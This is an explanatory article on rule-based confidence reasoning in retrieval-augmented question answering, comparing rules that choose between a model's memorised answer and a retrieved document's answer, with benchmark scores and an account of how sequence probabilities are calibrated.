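# Rule-based confidence reasoning in retrieval-augmented question answering: when to keep the model's own answer and when to take the document's

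## Two answers to one question, and how the choice between them is scored

Rule-based confidence reasoning is a method for deciding whether a language model should keep an answer it gave from memory or replace it with the answer in a document. A program asks the model the same question without the document and then with it, measures the model's confidence in one or both answers, and applies a fixed rule to choose between them. A simple rule is to keep the answer from memory whenever the model's confidence in it is above 50%. *To Trust or Not to Trust?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) named the method and compared several such rules with prompts that leave the choice to the model.

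The method is used in retrieval-augmented question answering. A language model on its own answers from its parameters, the numbers set during training, so it has no information about later events and incomplete information about obscure ones. To fill these gaps, developers attach a search engine or document store, and the system adds text that seems relevant to the prompt alongside the user's question. ChatGPT was already doing this with Bing, and Gemini with Google Search, when *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) studied the practice. On the paper's questions, a correct document raised the accuracy of GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, from 46.7% to 94.1%.

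Retrieved text can also be wrong. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, cite a search engine that produced advice in May 2024 to put glue in pizza sauce and eat a rock a day. It had retrieved a forum joke and a satirical article, and the model reproduced them faithfully. Outdated pages, honest mistakes and planted falsehoods can also lead to wrong answers.

### The internal answer, the context answer and the four cases

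The *internal answer* is the one the model gives without a document. The *context answer* is what the supplied document states, as the model reads it. Huang and colleagues get it by having the model follow the document completely, even where the document is wrong. A *knowledge conflict* occurs when the two answers differ. Either answer can be right or wrong, which makes four cases.

One question in the study by Huang and colleagues asks which city Richard Daley was mayor of for 21 years. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, correctly answers Chicago from memory. If the document also names Chicago, both answers are right and either choice is correct. The test's false document names Philadelphia instead, so only the model's internal answer is right. In a worked example from the study's prompts, about Paul Caillaud's occupation, only the document is right. The internal answer is "football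 player", while the document, a short biography, correctly identifies him as a French pharmacist and politician.

Sometimes the model's answer and the document's answer are both wrong, so no rule for choosing between them can produce the right one. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation in adults. The reference value is 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory, and 45 mg when given a document in which the researchers had changed the dose to 45 mg.

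So the choice between the two answers affects the score only when exactly one of them is right. The conflict alone doesn't show which one that is, because the system has only two different strings and no answer key. Choosing between them requires another signal, and the candidate here is confidence.

### What happens when nothing arbitrates

Huang and colleagues motivate the method with a test on TriviaQA, a set of fairly easy trivia questions whose answers most language models have memorised. They gave GPT-4o 300 of the questions, and with no document it answered 90.7% correctly. Adding a correct document to the prompt raised accuracy by about 5 points, to 96.0%, while adding a wrong one lowered it by about 67 points, to 23.3%. The number of right answers fell from 272 to 70 with the wrong document, so the model missed at least 202 questions that it had answered correctly on its own.

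Some of that fall may have occurred because the model was following its prompt, which told it to use the information in the document and gave no hint that the document might be false. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested newer models with a fairer prompt, which mentioned that the passage could be incorrect and asked, in case of conflict, for the answer the model believed to be correct. On 1,827 questions about events that predate the models' knowledge cutoffs, GPT-5.1 still gave the planted false answer 42.7% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 79.9%. Those rates include questions the models could not answer alone, where relying on the passage is reasonable. DeepSeek-V3 could answer well under half of the 1,827 questions on its own.

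*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) removed that ambiguity by counting only questions that each model had first answered correctly on its own. When given a false document, six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), none larger than 32 billion parameters, replaced the right answer with the document's in 75.4% of cases. They switched to a wrong answer in 29.3% of cases when the document was true but concerned a different year, place or entity from the one in the question. A "wrong document" in this field is therefore one that yields a wrong answer *to the question asked*, even if every sentence in it is true.

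Larger models are better at rejecting a document's wrong answer, but they still accept some. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on multiple-choice questions that all five answer reliably without help. Most responses gave the document's wrong answer on every question set except FaithEval, whose documents are openly counterfactual. The GPT and Claude models kept their own answers most often. Results vary widely between models, and a figure from 2024 is not a reliable measure of the problem today.

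### The situated faithfulness score

A test made up only of wrong documents would be easy to beat. As Wu and colleagues point out, a system could excel at it by ignoring every document. A test with only correct documents has the mirror-image flaw, since copying wins. Huang and colleagues therefore measure two accuracies and average them:

- *Accuracy with correct documents* is the share of questions the system gets right when the document's answer is right.
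- *Accuracy with wrong documents* is the share it gets right when the document's answer is wrong.
- The *situated faithfulness score* is the sum of these two, divided by two.

The model's internal accuracy, p, is the share of questions it answers correctly with no document. When the document is correct, it contains the right answer, so accuracy can reach 1. When the document is wrong, the context answer is wrong by definition, so only the internal answer can be right, and accuracy can reach only p. The score is therefore at most (1 + p)/2, the average of these two limits.

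A system that ignores every document gives the same answer whichever document it receives. Since the test asks the same questions with correct and wrong documents, the system's accuracy is p on both, and so is its average. A system that follows every document and reads perfectly scores 100% with correct documents and 0% with wrong ones, so it averages 50% however much the model knows.

The same result falls out of the four cases. Because every question appears once with each kind of document, their shares are fixed:

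| Internal answer | Context answer | Share of the test | Ignoring documents | Following documents | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | p/2 | right | right | right |
| wrong | right | (1 − p)/2 | wrong | right | right |
| right | wrong | p/2 | right | wrong | right |
| wrong | wrong | (1 − p)/2 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| **Score** | | | **p** | **1/2** | **(1 + p)/2** |

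A rule can improve on ignoring the documents by at most (1 − p)/2. For GPT-4o on TriviaQA, where the internal accuracy p is 90.7%, that is less than 5 points, which limits accuracy to 95.4%. A large gain over the ordinary document prompt can therefore come mostly from ignoring the documents, so any rule also has to be compared with the internal accuracy.

The ceiling is also slightly too high, because it assumes that the model never misreads a correct document. GPT-4o with correct documents and the ordinary prompt got 84.7% on the ClashEval questions and 88.7% on NaturalQA, another of the sets. The score also counts a refusal to answer as a miss, the same as a wrong answer, though someone looking up a drug dose would much rather have the refusal. When Pham Van and Tran gave Llama-3.1-8B false facts on questions it could answer alone, it was right 12.0% of the time, wrong 19.9% of the time,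 and declined to commit itself in the remaining cases, about two thirds.

### Six question sets, each with right and wrong documents

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o mini and Llama-3-8B on questions from six sources, including TriviaQA, described earlier. NaturalQA contains questions like those people type into search engines. PopQA covers subjects ranging from the famous to ones a model may never have memorised, and FreshQA includes questions whose answers change over time. Wu and colleagues built the 1,294 ClashEval questions, which cover six domains, including drug doses, Olympic records and recent news. RedditQA is a new set of multiple-choice questions. Each model received every question twice, once with a correct document and once with a wrong one.

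The table compares three numbers for GPT-4o. The internal accuracy is also the score the model would get by ignoring every document. The ordinary prompt contains only the document and the question.

| Question set | Test questions | Where the wrong documents came from | Internal accuracy | Score with the ordinary prompt | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedditQA | 176 | real Reddit posts | 84.1 | 53.7 | 92.1 |
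| FreshQA | 300 | GPT-4o rewrites of correct documents | 63.3 | 49.7 | 81.7 |
| ClashEval | 300 | correct documents with the answer altered | 39.0 | 54.7 | 69.5 |
| TriviaQA | 300 | GPT-4o rewrites of correct documents | 90.7 | 59.7 | 95.4 |
| PopQA | 300 | an earlier collection, ConflictQA | 81.0 | 54.8 | 90.5 |
| NaturalQA | 300 | GPT-4o rewrites of correct documents | 66.7 | 50.7 | 83.4 |
| Average | | | 70.8 | 53.9 | 85.4 |

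GPT-4o would have scored higher without documents on five of the six sets. The exception is ClashEval, where its own answers are least accurate. At these sample sizes, chance alone can move an accuracy near 50% by about six points in either direction (seven for RedditQA), so small differences between rules on one set are weak evidence that one rule is better.

For TriviaQA, NaturalQA and FreshQA, the researchers fetched correct documents from the web and used a second model to check that each supported the right answer. When a document did not, GPT-4o wrote one that did. GPT-4o then altered the correct documents so that they led to a wrong answer, and a filter removed giveaway words such as "fake" and "imaginary". For PopQA, the researchers added details to ambiguous questions and accepted synonyms. "Who directs Amy?", for example, has more than one answer because more than one film is called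 *Amy*. In ClashEval, Wu and colleagues had changed the answer inside the document by measured amounts. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, shifted years by up to a century, and replaced names with similar ones (Bob Green became Rob Greene) or absurd ones (Blob Lawnface).

All of those errors are manufactured, so RedditQA instead uses posts that people actually wrote as its wrong documents. A claim detector picked out posts with factual content, and GPT-4o marked the claims that looked incorrect or doubtful. For each of these claims, GPT-4o wrote a question with four options: the right answer, the post's answer and two decoys. Another model checked that the post led to the wrong option. Human annotators then looked up evidence, fixed flawed questions where possible and discarded those they couldn't fix. This left 226 questions, 50 of which the researchers set aside for development.

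One post about asylum policy mentions in passing that Australia permanently resettles 80,000 refugees a year. GPT-4o's draft question asked for the number according to "the latest data", which would have become outdated, so the annotators limited the question to the years 2010 to 2020. The correct option became 10,000 to 20,000, and the option matching the post became 70,000 to 90,000. Three of the ten yearly totals that the annotators copied from the Australian parliament's website fall outside the range marked correct, one of them at 5,947. None is close to the post's figure, so the question still distinguishes the correct answer from the post's. Another post, on the price of storage upgrades for Apple laptops, was discarded because the answer depended on the model, the country and the month.

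Huang and colleagues tested whether invented errors mislead a model in the same way as real ones, using RedditQA, Llama-3-8B and the ordinary prompt. Accuracy was 9.7% with the original Reddit posts and 11.4% with machine-altered versions of correct documents, so the synthetic documents look like a fair stand-in for human error, at least for this model. Style made more difference. Accuracy fell to 3.4% when the same wrong answer came in an encyclopedia-like article with made-up citations, and rose to 16.5% when it came in an anecdote.

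Every question has one correct and one wrong document, so the *document reliability rate*, the share of documents whose answer is right, is 50% by construction. It is not an estimate of how often search engines return correct documents. Wu and colleagues similarly warn that their own test contains an artificially high rate of errors and does not estimate how often models make errors in ordinary use. The document reliability rate also affects which rule scores best. At a rate r, a fixed rule's accuracy is r times its accuracy with correct documents plus (1 − r) times its accuracy with wrong ones, and the situated faithfulness score is the value at r = 50%. With GPT-4o's TriviaQA figures, the ordinary prompt would score higher than ignoring the documents once more than about 93% of them were right.

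### Calibration and discrimination

Rules that choose by confidence need a confidence score, a number between 0% and 100% assigned to an answer. Such a score can be good in two ways.

*Calibration* is how closely the stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. Among answers given at 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), for which zero is a perfect score. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence and finds the absolute difference between the average confidence and the share correct in each bin. The ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

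*Discrimination* is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. The measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Random ranking gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. Only the order counts, so halving every confidence doesn't change AUROC but can make the ECE much worse.

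Suppose a model has answered ten questions from memory, five correctly and five not. Here are three confidence scores it might have produced:

| Score | Confidence in the 5 right answers | Confidence in the 5 wrong answers | ECE | AUROC | Best situated faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | all 50% | all 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Overconfident | all 95% | all 85% | 45% | 100% | 75% |
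| Two-level | four at 80%, one at 20% | one at 80%, four at 20% | 0% | 80% | 65% |

The flat score is perfectly calibrated. Its only bin has an average confidence of 50%, and 50% of the answers are right. But all 25 pairings of a right answer with a wrong one are ties, so AUROC is 12.5/25, or 50%. Huang and colleagues use this example to show that calibration alone doesn't help in choosing between answers. Any cut-off either keeps all ten answers or replaces all ten, and accuracy is 50% either way.

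The overconfident score is badly calibrated. Every answer in the bin around 95% is right, so confidence and accuracy differ by 5 points. Every answer in the bin around 85% is wrong, so they differ by 85. Each bin holds half the answers, which makes the ECE (5 + 85)/2 = 45%. Yet every right answer has a higher confidence score than every wrong one. A rule with its cut-off at 90% keeps the five right answers and takes the document's answer for the other five, so its accuracy is 100% with correct documents and 50% with wrong ones. The average, 75%, is the highest possible for a model that knows half the answers. With a cut-off at 50%, the same rule would keep all ten of the model's answers and score 50%. Good discrimination therefore helps only if the cut-off falls between the scores of the right and wrong answers, and poor calibration makes that point hard to guess.

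The two-level score has both qualities, though imperfectly. Four of the five answers at 80% are right, as is one of the five at 20%, so both gaps are zero. When each right answer is paired with each wrong one, the right answer has the higher score in 16 pairs, the two tie in 8, and the wrong answer has the higher score in 1. Counting each tie as half gives (16 + 4)/25 = 80%. Keeping the model's own answer above a 50% cut-off and taking the document's below it gives nine right answers out of ten when the documents are correct and four out of ten when they are wrong.

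Real scores can also rank answers well but be poorly calibrated. Huang and colleagues measured GPT-4o's *internal confidence*, its confidence in its internal answers, using the probability the model assigned to the words of each answer. The ranking was about equally good on both datasets, with an AUROC of 84.3% on TriviaQA and 83.8% on ClashEval, but the ECE was 6.5% on TriviaQA and 27.6% on ClashEval. In their own, larger set of ClashEval questions, Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave its remembered answers an average probability of 67.5%, though only 46.7% of them were correct.

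## The rules that choose between the two answers

Huang and colleagues tested five rules. For each question, a program records the internal answer, the context answer and a confidence signal for one or both. An if-then rule uses the signal to pick one of the recorded answers.

The rule alone makes that choice. The model can't generate an argument for either answer or produce a third one, so the two answers, the signal and the rule fully explain the system's final answer.

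The program gets the internal answer separately because a model that has just read a document tends to repeat it. Pham Van and Tran gave Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model much newer than those in the main study, wrong documents on questions it could answer without them. The prompt allowed the model to use its own knowledge, but only 8.2% of its answers were right. Accuracy rose to 67.0% when their system first had the model write short notes from its own knowledge and kept them separate from the document.

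Each signal is either a number or a verdict. The number here is the sequence probability, which is roughly the average probability the model assigned to the pieces of its answer. To get a verdict, the program prompts the model to classify an answer or a document as correct ("True") or incorrect ("False").

### Five if-then rules

- *Internal confidence threshold* (InternalConf): if the internal confidence is above the threshold, return the internal answer. Otherwise return the context answer.
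- *Context confidence threshold* (ContextConf): if the context confidence is above the threshold, return the context answer. Otherwise return the internal answer.
- *Internal self-evaluation* (InternalEval): if the model judges its internal answer to be true, return that answer. Otherwise return the context answer.
- *Context self-evaluation* (ContextEval): if the model judges that the document answers the question correctly, return the context answer. Otherwise return the internal answer.
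- *Token probability correction* (TPC): if the internal confidence is higher than the context confidence, return the internal answer. Otherwise return the context answer.

The threshold is 50% unless the developer has labelled questions on which to tune it.

InternalConf and InternalEval use no information about the document, so they make the same choice whether the text comes from a medical reference or a forum joke. A system using either rule can therefore skip the search when the model is confident, but this may save little time. In *Know Before You Fetch*, a 2026 study of confidence-based retrieval, answering from memory took nearly as long as answering with one passage, so a system has to skip the search on most questions to get any faster.

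The internal threshold predates the name InternalConf. *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2023) describes a method that fetches more documents while the model writes a long text. Huang and colleagues point out that for a single short answer, this method reduces to InternalConf, except that it applies the threshold to individual tokens (words or parts of words) instead of the whole answer. They also tested this token-level version, which scored within half a point of InternalConf on both GPT models.

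Token probability correction comes from Wu and colleagues, who found that models adopt a document's answer less often when their own answer has a high probability. The effect was modest. Depending on the subject, models followed the document 1 to 4.5 percentage points less often for each 10-point rise in that probability. The rule turns this tendency into a strict comparison of probabilities. On cases where only one source was right, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 69.3%. The share of these cases in which GPT-4o wrongly followed the document fell from 30.4% to 19.4%, while the share in which it wrongly kept its own answer rose from 2.1% to 4.3%. GPT-3.5 and Llama-3 each gained nearly 6 points in accuracy.

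### One question through all five rules

The rules can disagree on the question about Richard Daley, where the correct internal answer is Chicago and the wrong context answer is Philadelphia. Huang and colleagues don't report the signals for this question, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the internal confidence is 80%, the context confidence is 95%, and the model judges "Chicago" to be true but, in a separate prompt, also judges the document to be correct.

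| Rule | Condition | Met? | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternalConf | 80% is above 50% | yes | Chicago |
| ContextConf | 95% is above 50% | yes | Philadelphia |
| InternalEval | the model judges "Chicago" true | yes | Chicago |
| ContextEval | the model judges the document correct | yes | Philadelphia |
| TPC | 80% is higher than 95% | no | Philadelphia |

The two verdicts contradict each other, since the question has only one answer. This can happen because the model judges its internal answer and the document in separate prompts, and neither prompt includes both. Each self-evaluation rule uses only one verdict, so the contradiction goes unnoticed.

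Small changes to the invented numbers alter some of the answers. At 97% internal confidence, TPC would also return Chicago. At 40%, InternalConf would switch to Philadelphia, and only InternalEval would still be right.

Now suppose the signals are the same, but the document is right and the model's memory is wrong, as in the question about Paul Caillaud. Every rule makes the same choice as before, so InternalConf and InternalEval wrongly keep "football player", and the other three rules correctly return "pharmacist and politician". How well a rule works therefore depends on how well its signal predicts which answer is right, and measuring that takes a test on many questions.

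### Scores on the six question sets

The table gives the average situated faithfulness score over the six question sets, with a threshold of 50% where the rule needs one.

| Method | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 53.9 | 51.7 | 51.0 |
| ContextConf | 62.1 | 53.2 | 50.0 |
| ContextEval | 72.4 | 63.5 | 53.1 |
| TPC | 73.0 | 58.4 | 53.5 |
| InternalEval | 72.6 | 65.0 | 54.1 |
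| InternalConf | 74.3 | 66.9 | 58.7 |
| *Never using the document* | 70.8 | 59.0 | 47.4 |
| *Ceiling* | 85.4 | 79.5 | 73.7 |

InternalConf has the highest average of the five rules for all three models. It beats the ordinary prompt by 20.4 points with GPT-4o, 15.2 with GPT-4o mini and 7.7 with Llama-3-8B. But with GPT-4o, four of the rules are within two points of each other. The six sets contain only about 1,700 questions, so the order of those four could easily change in another sample.

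ContextConf applies the same kind of score and the same threshold as InternalConf to the context answer. It scores 9 to 14 points lower than InternalConf, and with Llama-3-8B it does slightly worse than the ordinary prompt. The two self-evaluation rules, which use verdicts instead of probabilities, differ by at most 1.5 points, so the large gap between internal and context signals appears only with probabilities.

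TPC does well with GPT-4o but poorly with GPT-4o mini, where it does worse than never using the document. One likely reason is that the two probabilities aren't on the same scale. Wu and colleagues found that the probabilities of answers given with a document cluster near the top of the range, while those of remembered answers are spread almost evenly. A remembered answer therefore needs an unusually high probability to be chosen. Comparing percentiles instead is one attempt to correct for this.

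Huang and colleagues also had the model delete the sentences it classified as false and answer from the rest. The three models scored 55.1, 49.4 and 46.4, so this helped GPT-4o slightly and hurt the other two. Keeping the model's own answer available seems to matter more than removing suspect sentences from the document.

### How much of the gain comes from ignoring documents

The gain over the ordinary prompt makes InternalConf look better than it is. With GPT-4o, InternalConf gains 20.4 points, but never using a document would gain 16.9.

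A stricter measure is the share of the available gain that the rule captures. The available gain is the difference between the score from never using the document and the ceiling. For GPT-4o, InternalConf gains 3.5 of the 14.6 available points, or 24%. The share is 39% for GPT-4o mini (7.9 of 20.5) and 43% for Llama-3-8B (11.3 of 26.3). For GPT-4o, the other rules capture at most 15%, and ContextConf loses 8.7 points.

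The gain also varies greatly between question sets. This table shows InternalConf's score minus the score for never using the document, in points:

| Question set | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedditQA | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| TriviaQA | −0.2 | +1.6 | +4.1 |
| NaturalQA | +2.4 | +4.7 | +8.6 |
| PopQA | +2.7 | +10.3 | +15.5 |
| FreshQA | +3.6 | +8.0 | +13.8 |
| ClashEval | +12.1 | +22.6 | +25.4 |

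On RedditQA, the only set with errors that people really made, the rule adds almost nothing for any model. On TriviaQA, it slightly lowers GPT-4o's score. GPT-4o answers 272 of the 300 questions correctly on its own. With InternalConf, it gets 279 right when the documents are correct and 264 when they are wrong, so replacing low-confidence answers gains 7 questions in one half of the test and loses 8 in the other. In general, the gain over never using the document is half the difference between the number of questions gained and the number lost, so the rule helps only if the answers it replaces are wrong more often than right.

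The large gains on ClashEval should be measured against a different baseline. All three models answer fewer than 40% of those questions correctly from memory, so almost any use of documents beats never using them. The ordinary prompt outscores InternalConf on this set with every model, by 54.7 to 51.1 for GPT-4o, 48.7 to 42.6 for GPT-4o mini, and 49.4 to 44.7 for Llama-3-8B.

A fair test therefore compares the rule with the better of two simple policies: always ignoring the document or always following it. If the model reads the document perfectly, the most a rule can gain over the better policy is (1 − p)/2 when the internal accuracy p is above one half, and p/2 when it is below. This gain peaks at 25 percentage points when p is one half and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

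Suppose a developer chooses, for each question set, either to ignore the document or to use the ordinary prompt, whichever scores higher. The averages are then 73.4 for GPT-4o, 63.8 for GPT-4o mini and 58.1 for Llama-3-8B. InternalConf beats them by 0.9, 3.1 and about 0.5 points. The comparison is a little unfair to InternalConf, because the developer needs some labelled questions to choose a policy for each set, while InternalConf with a 50% threshold needs none. Even so, most of its advantage comes from ignoring documents on subjects the model knows and using them more on subjects it doesn't, and much less comes from telling right and wrong answers apart within a subject.

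Later studies with other models and documents are consistent with this. Choosing between the two answers can help least where the model knows very little, as in *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA* (2026). Its four models, fine-tuned on the subject matter, answered only 5.8% to 8.1% of 2,860 questions correctly without retrieval. They were right where retrieval was wrong on just 5 to 14 questions. Even with the best threshold, picked in hindsight, the rule always used the document's answer.

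*Beyond Self-Knowledge* (2026) covers a middle case. It applies the same threshold rule to models that include versions of Gemini and Claude, and measures F1, a score for the overlap between an answer and the reference. Mean F1 was 0.401 without retrieval, 0.467 with retrieval on every question and 0.483 with the rule. The rule differed significantly from constant retrieval in only three of 18 test settings, and in one of those three, constant retrieval was better.

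A rule for choosing between the two answers can help a newer model a lot on one set of questions and very little on another. In Lai and Huang's tests, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 1,422 of 1,825 questions (78%) about older events without a passage. If half the passages were right, a perfect rule could raise that accuracy by 11 points. On events after their knowledge cutoffs, the six models tested correctly answered only 1.3% to 10.0% of questions without a passage. If half the passages were right here too, a perfect rule could add at most 5 points to the accuracy of always following the passage.

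### What each rule loses when the document is right

Every rule sometimes rejects a correct document. The next table splits the scores into accuracy with correct documents and accuracy with wrong ones, each averaged over the six question sets.

| Method | GPT-4o: correct / wrong | GPT-4o mini: correct / wrong | Llama-3-8B: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 92.6 / 15.2 | 93.3 / 10.1 | 91.8 / 10.2 |
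| ContextEval | 89.9 / 54.9 | 87.4 / 39.6 | 74.6 / 31.7 |
| TPC | 88.9 / 57.1 | 90.0 / 26.7 | 85.1 / 21.8 |
| ContextConf | 85.4 / 38.9 | 88.0 / 18.5 | 80.7 / 19.4 |
| InternalEval | 83.9 / 61.3 | 79.7 / 50.3 | 67.0 / 41.3 |
| InternalConf | 82.6 / 66.0 | 81.4 / 52.5 | 74.1 / 43.3 |
| *Never using the document* | 70.8 / 70.8 | 59.0 / 59.0 | 47.4 / 47.4 |

Compared with the ordinary prompt, InternalConf loses 10 points on correct documents with GPT-4o, 12 with GPT-4o mini and 18 with Llama-3-8B. It gains 51, 42 and 33 points, respectively, on incorrect documents. This tradeoff is good when half the documents are incorrect, as in this test, but worse when few are.

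Rules with similar averages can behave differently. With GPT-4o, ContextEval and InternalConf are 2 points apart overall, but ContextEval is 7 points better with correct documents and 11 points worse with wrong ones. A developer who trusts the document collection might reasonably prefer ContextEval despite its lower average.

With all three models, TPC is more accurate than ContextConf on both correct and wrong documents, so on these averages it is more accurate whatever the mix of the two. InternalConf is also more accurate than InternalEval on both kinds of document with the two smaller models, but with GPT-4o, InternalEval is slightly better on correct documents.

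InternalConf's largest loss with GPT-4o is on ClashEval. With correct documents, the ordinary prompt gets 84.7% of the questions right and InternalConf only 61.6%, or about 69 fewer of the 300 questions. GPT-4o's internal answers are wrong on 61% of this set, but many of these wrong answers have a probability above 50%, so the rule keeps them and discards the correct document. In Wu and colleagues' full set, GPT-4o gave its remembered drug doses an average probability of 81.8%, though only 57.8% were correct. The rule would therefore keep a wrong dose that had a high probability, even when the reference page gave the right one.

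ClashEval also shows a flaw in the scoring. With wrong documents, InternalConf gets 40.6% of the questions right, which is above the ceiling set by GPT-4o's internal accuracy of 39.0%. This is likely because the grading accepts any response that contains the reference answer. If the right dose is 30 mg and the altered document says 300 mg, the response "300" contains "30" and may count as correct.

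The self-evaluation rules lose the most accuracy on FreshQA, where some answers change over time. With correct documents and the ordinary prompt, Llama-3-8B gets 91.3% right. ContextEval cuts this to 50.0% and InternalEval to 55.7%. Llama-3-8B answers only about a third of these questions correctly on its own, so rejecting a correct document usually leaves it with a wrong answer. Outdated training data may contribute to these rejections, since a model trained on last year's answer can easily classify a document with this year's answer as false.

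## Sequence probability as a measure of what the model knows

The best of the five rules, InternalConf, uses a signal that takes almost no extra computation. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. The program records the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote and combines them into one number. The method of combining them can change which answer the rule returns.

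### Three ways to combine token probabilities

For an answer of n tokens, let p₁ be the probability of the first token given the question, p₂ the probability of the second given the question and the first token, and so on up to pₙ.

- *Product*: p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ
- *Geometric mean*: (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)
- *Mean token probability*: (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/n

The product of the token probabilities has the clearest meaning, because it is the probability that the model writes exactly this answer when it samples each token according to its probabilities. But each extra token can only lower the product. *Confidence over Time* (2026) points out that longer responses therefore get smaller values whether or not they are correct.

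The geometric mean corrects for length by taking the nth root of the product of the n token probabilities. Programs usually average the logarithms of the probabilities and then exponentiate the result, which gives the same number. *LUMOS* (2026), a study of how training data shapes a model's factual answers, uses the geometric mean to avoid favouring short or long answers. The mean token probability also corrects for length, but a single unlikely token lowers it less.

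Here are all three for one short answer and two long ones, with invented probabilities:

| Answer | Token probabilities | Product | Geometric mean | Mean token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, fairly sure | 60% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Long, well known | eight tokens at 90% | 43.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Long, a guess | 5%, 98%, 99%, 99% | 4.8% | 46.8% | 75.3% |

With a 50% threshold, all three versions keep the short answer. The product rejects the well-known long answer, although the model gave every token a probability of 90%. The last row could be a guessed name, where the model picked the first token with a probability of 5% and then finished spelling the name. The geometric mean narrowly rejects this guess, and the mean token probability keeps it. If the first token had a probability of 10%, the geometric mean would be 55.7% and would keep the guess too.

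Real answers often look like the last row. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Alignment Paradox* that the first token mostly settles the choice between candidate names, and the remaining tokens are then nearly certain. Averaging therefore mixes one informative probability with several uninformative ones.

Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, measured how much the choice matters on TriviaQA. They tested the product and perplexity, which is the inverse of the geometric mean, on four small open models:

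| Model | AUROC: product / geometric mean | ECE: product / geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.6 / 71.0 | 52.4 / 73.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 84.7 / 82.1 | 21.7 / 60.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61.8 / 62.8 | 29.0 / 64.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.7 / 60.6 | 51.8 / 37.9 |

The two versions rank answers about equally well, differing by at most 3.4 points. Their calibration differs by 14 to 39 points, so a 50% threshold can be reasonable for one and useless for the other. Ranking quality depends more on the model than on the formula. Qwen3-4B's probabilities separate right from wrong answers well, while those of the two Llama models are not much better than chance. Scores based on repeated samples reached an AUROC above 80% on the same Llama models, so the weakness is in the token probabilities, not the questions.

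### Why the probability should reflect knowledge

During its initial training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. The training penalises it for giving a low probability to the token that came next, and the average penalty is smallest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. If many pages say that Richard Daley was mayor of Chicago, the model gives "Chicago" most of the probability after "Richard Daley was mayor of". If it has seen little about a mayor, it spreads the probability over several plausible cities.

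Sequence probability measures what the model knows only when the model has to answer from its parameters. With a document in the prompt, the model can copy the answer, and a high probability may show only that the answer was easy to find in the text. Even without a document, the probability reflects what people write, so a popular misconception can score as high as a fact.

The link is strong in base models, which have had only this initial training. *The Alignment Paradox* tested five of them, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. Their expected calibration error was between 1.7% and 9.7% when confidence was measured by the geometric mean. Between 96% and 97% of the answers with a probability of at least 95% were right.

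### What weakens the link

One cause is that a model can word the same answer in several ways. Suppose it gives a dose of 30 mg 90% of the time, but splits this between "30 mg" (45%), "30 milligrams" (30%) and "thirty milligrams" (15%). The most likely wording has a probability of only 45%, so with the product and a 50% threshold, InternalConf would discard an answer the model gives 90% of the time.

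Questions with several correct answers have the same effect. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, wrote 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six correct answers, such as naming one person who won a given award between two years. As the number of correct answers rose from one to six, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B rose from 48.0% to 61.7%, but its average confidence, based on sequence probability, fell from 77.6% to 71.0%. A threshold rule would therefore tend to use the document more often on questions where the model needs it less.

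Extra words around the answer raise the score. Suppose a model gives "Chicago" a probability of 30% but writes "The answer is Chicago." If each of the other four tokens has a probability of 99%, the geometric mean is 78% and the mean token probability is 85%. The program should score only the tokens of the answer itself, or make the model reply with only the answer.

Reasoning before the answer causes a related problem that is harder to fix. Once a model has written out an argument for Philadelphia, "Philadelphia" is the obvious next word, however weak the argument. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), a study of mathematics questions, found that answer tokens can be very likely even after incorrect reasoning. It also found that unlikely tokens within the reasoning can be a sign of an error, which scoring only the final answer would miss.

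The largest distortion in these studies comes from post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant that follows instructions. *The Alignment Paradox* compared each of its five base models with the post-trained version. The number of wrong answers with a probability of at least 95% rose from 38–104 per model to 560–2,061. The calibration error rose to 26–40%. Accuracy also fell by 8 to 11 points, which explains some but not most of that increase.

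Three of the post-trained models still made 4.1 to 13.7 times as many of these confident errors as the base models when both received the same plain prompts, so the chat format alone does not explain the change.

Post-training made sequence probability a much less accurate estimate of the chance that an answer was right, but high-probability answers were still right far more often than the rest. Of the post-trained models' answers with a probability of 95% or above, 74% to 89% were right, compared with 38% to 48% of all their answers.

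One proposed explanation is that reward models, which grade responses during post-training, favour confident responses whether or not they are correct. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence for this. Another, from *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), is that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing.

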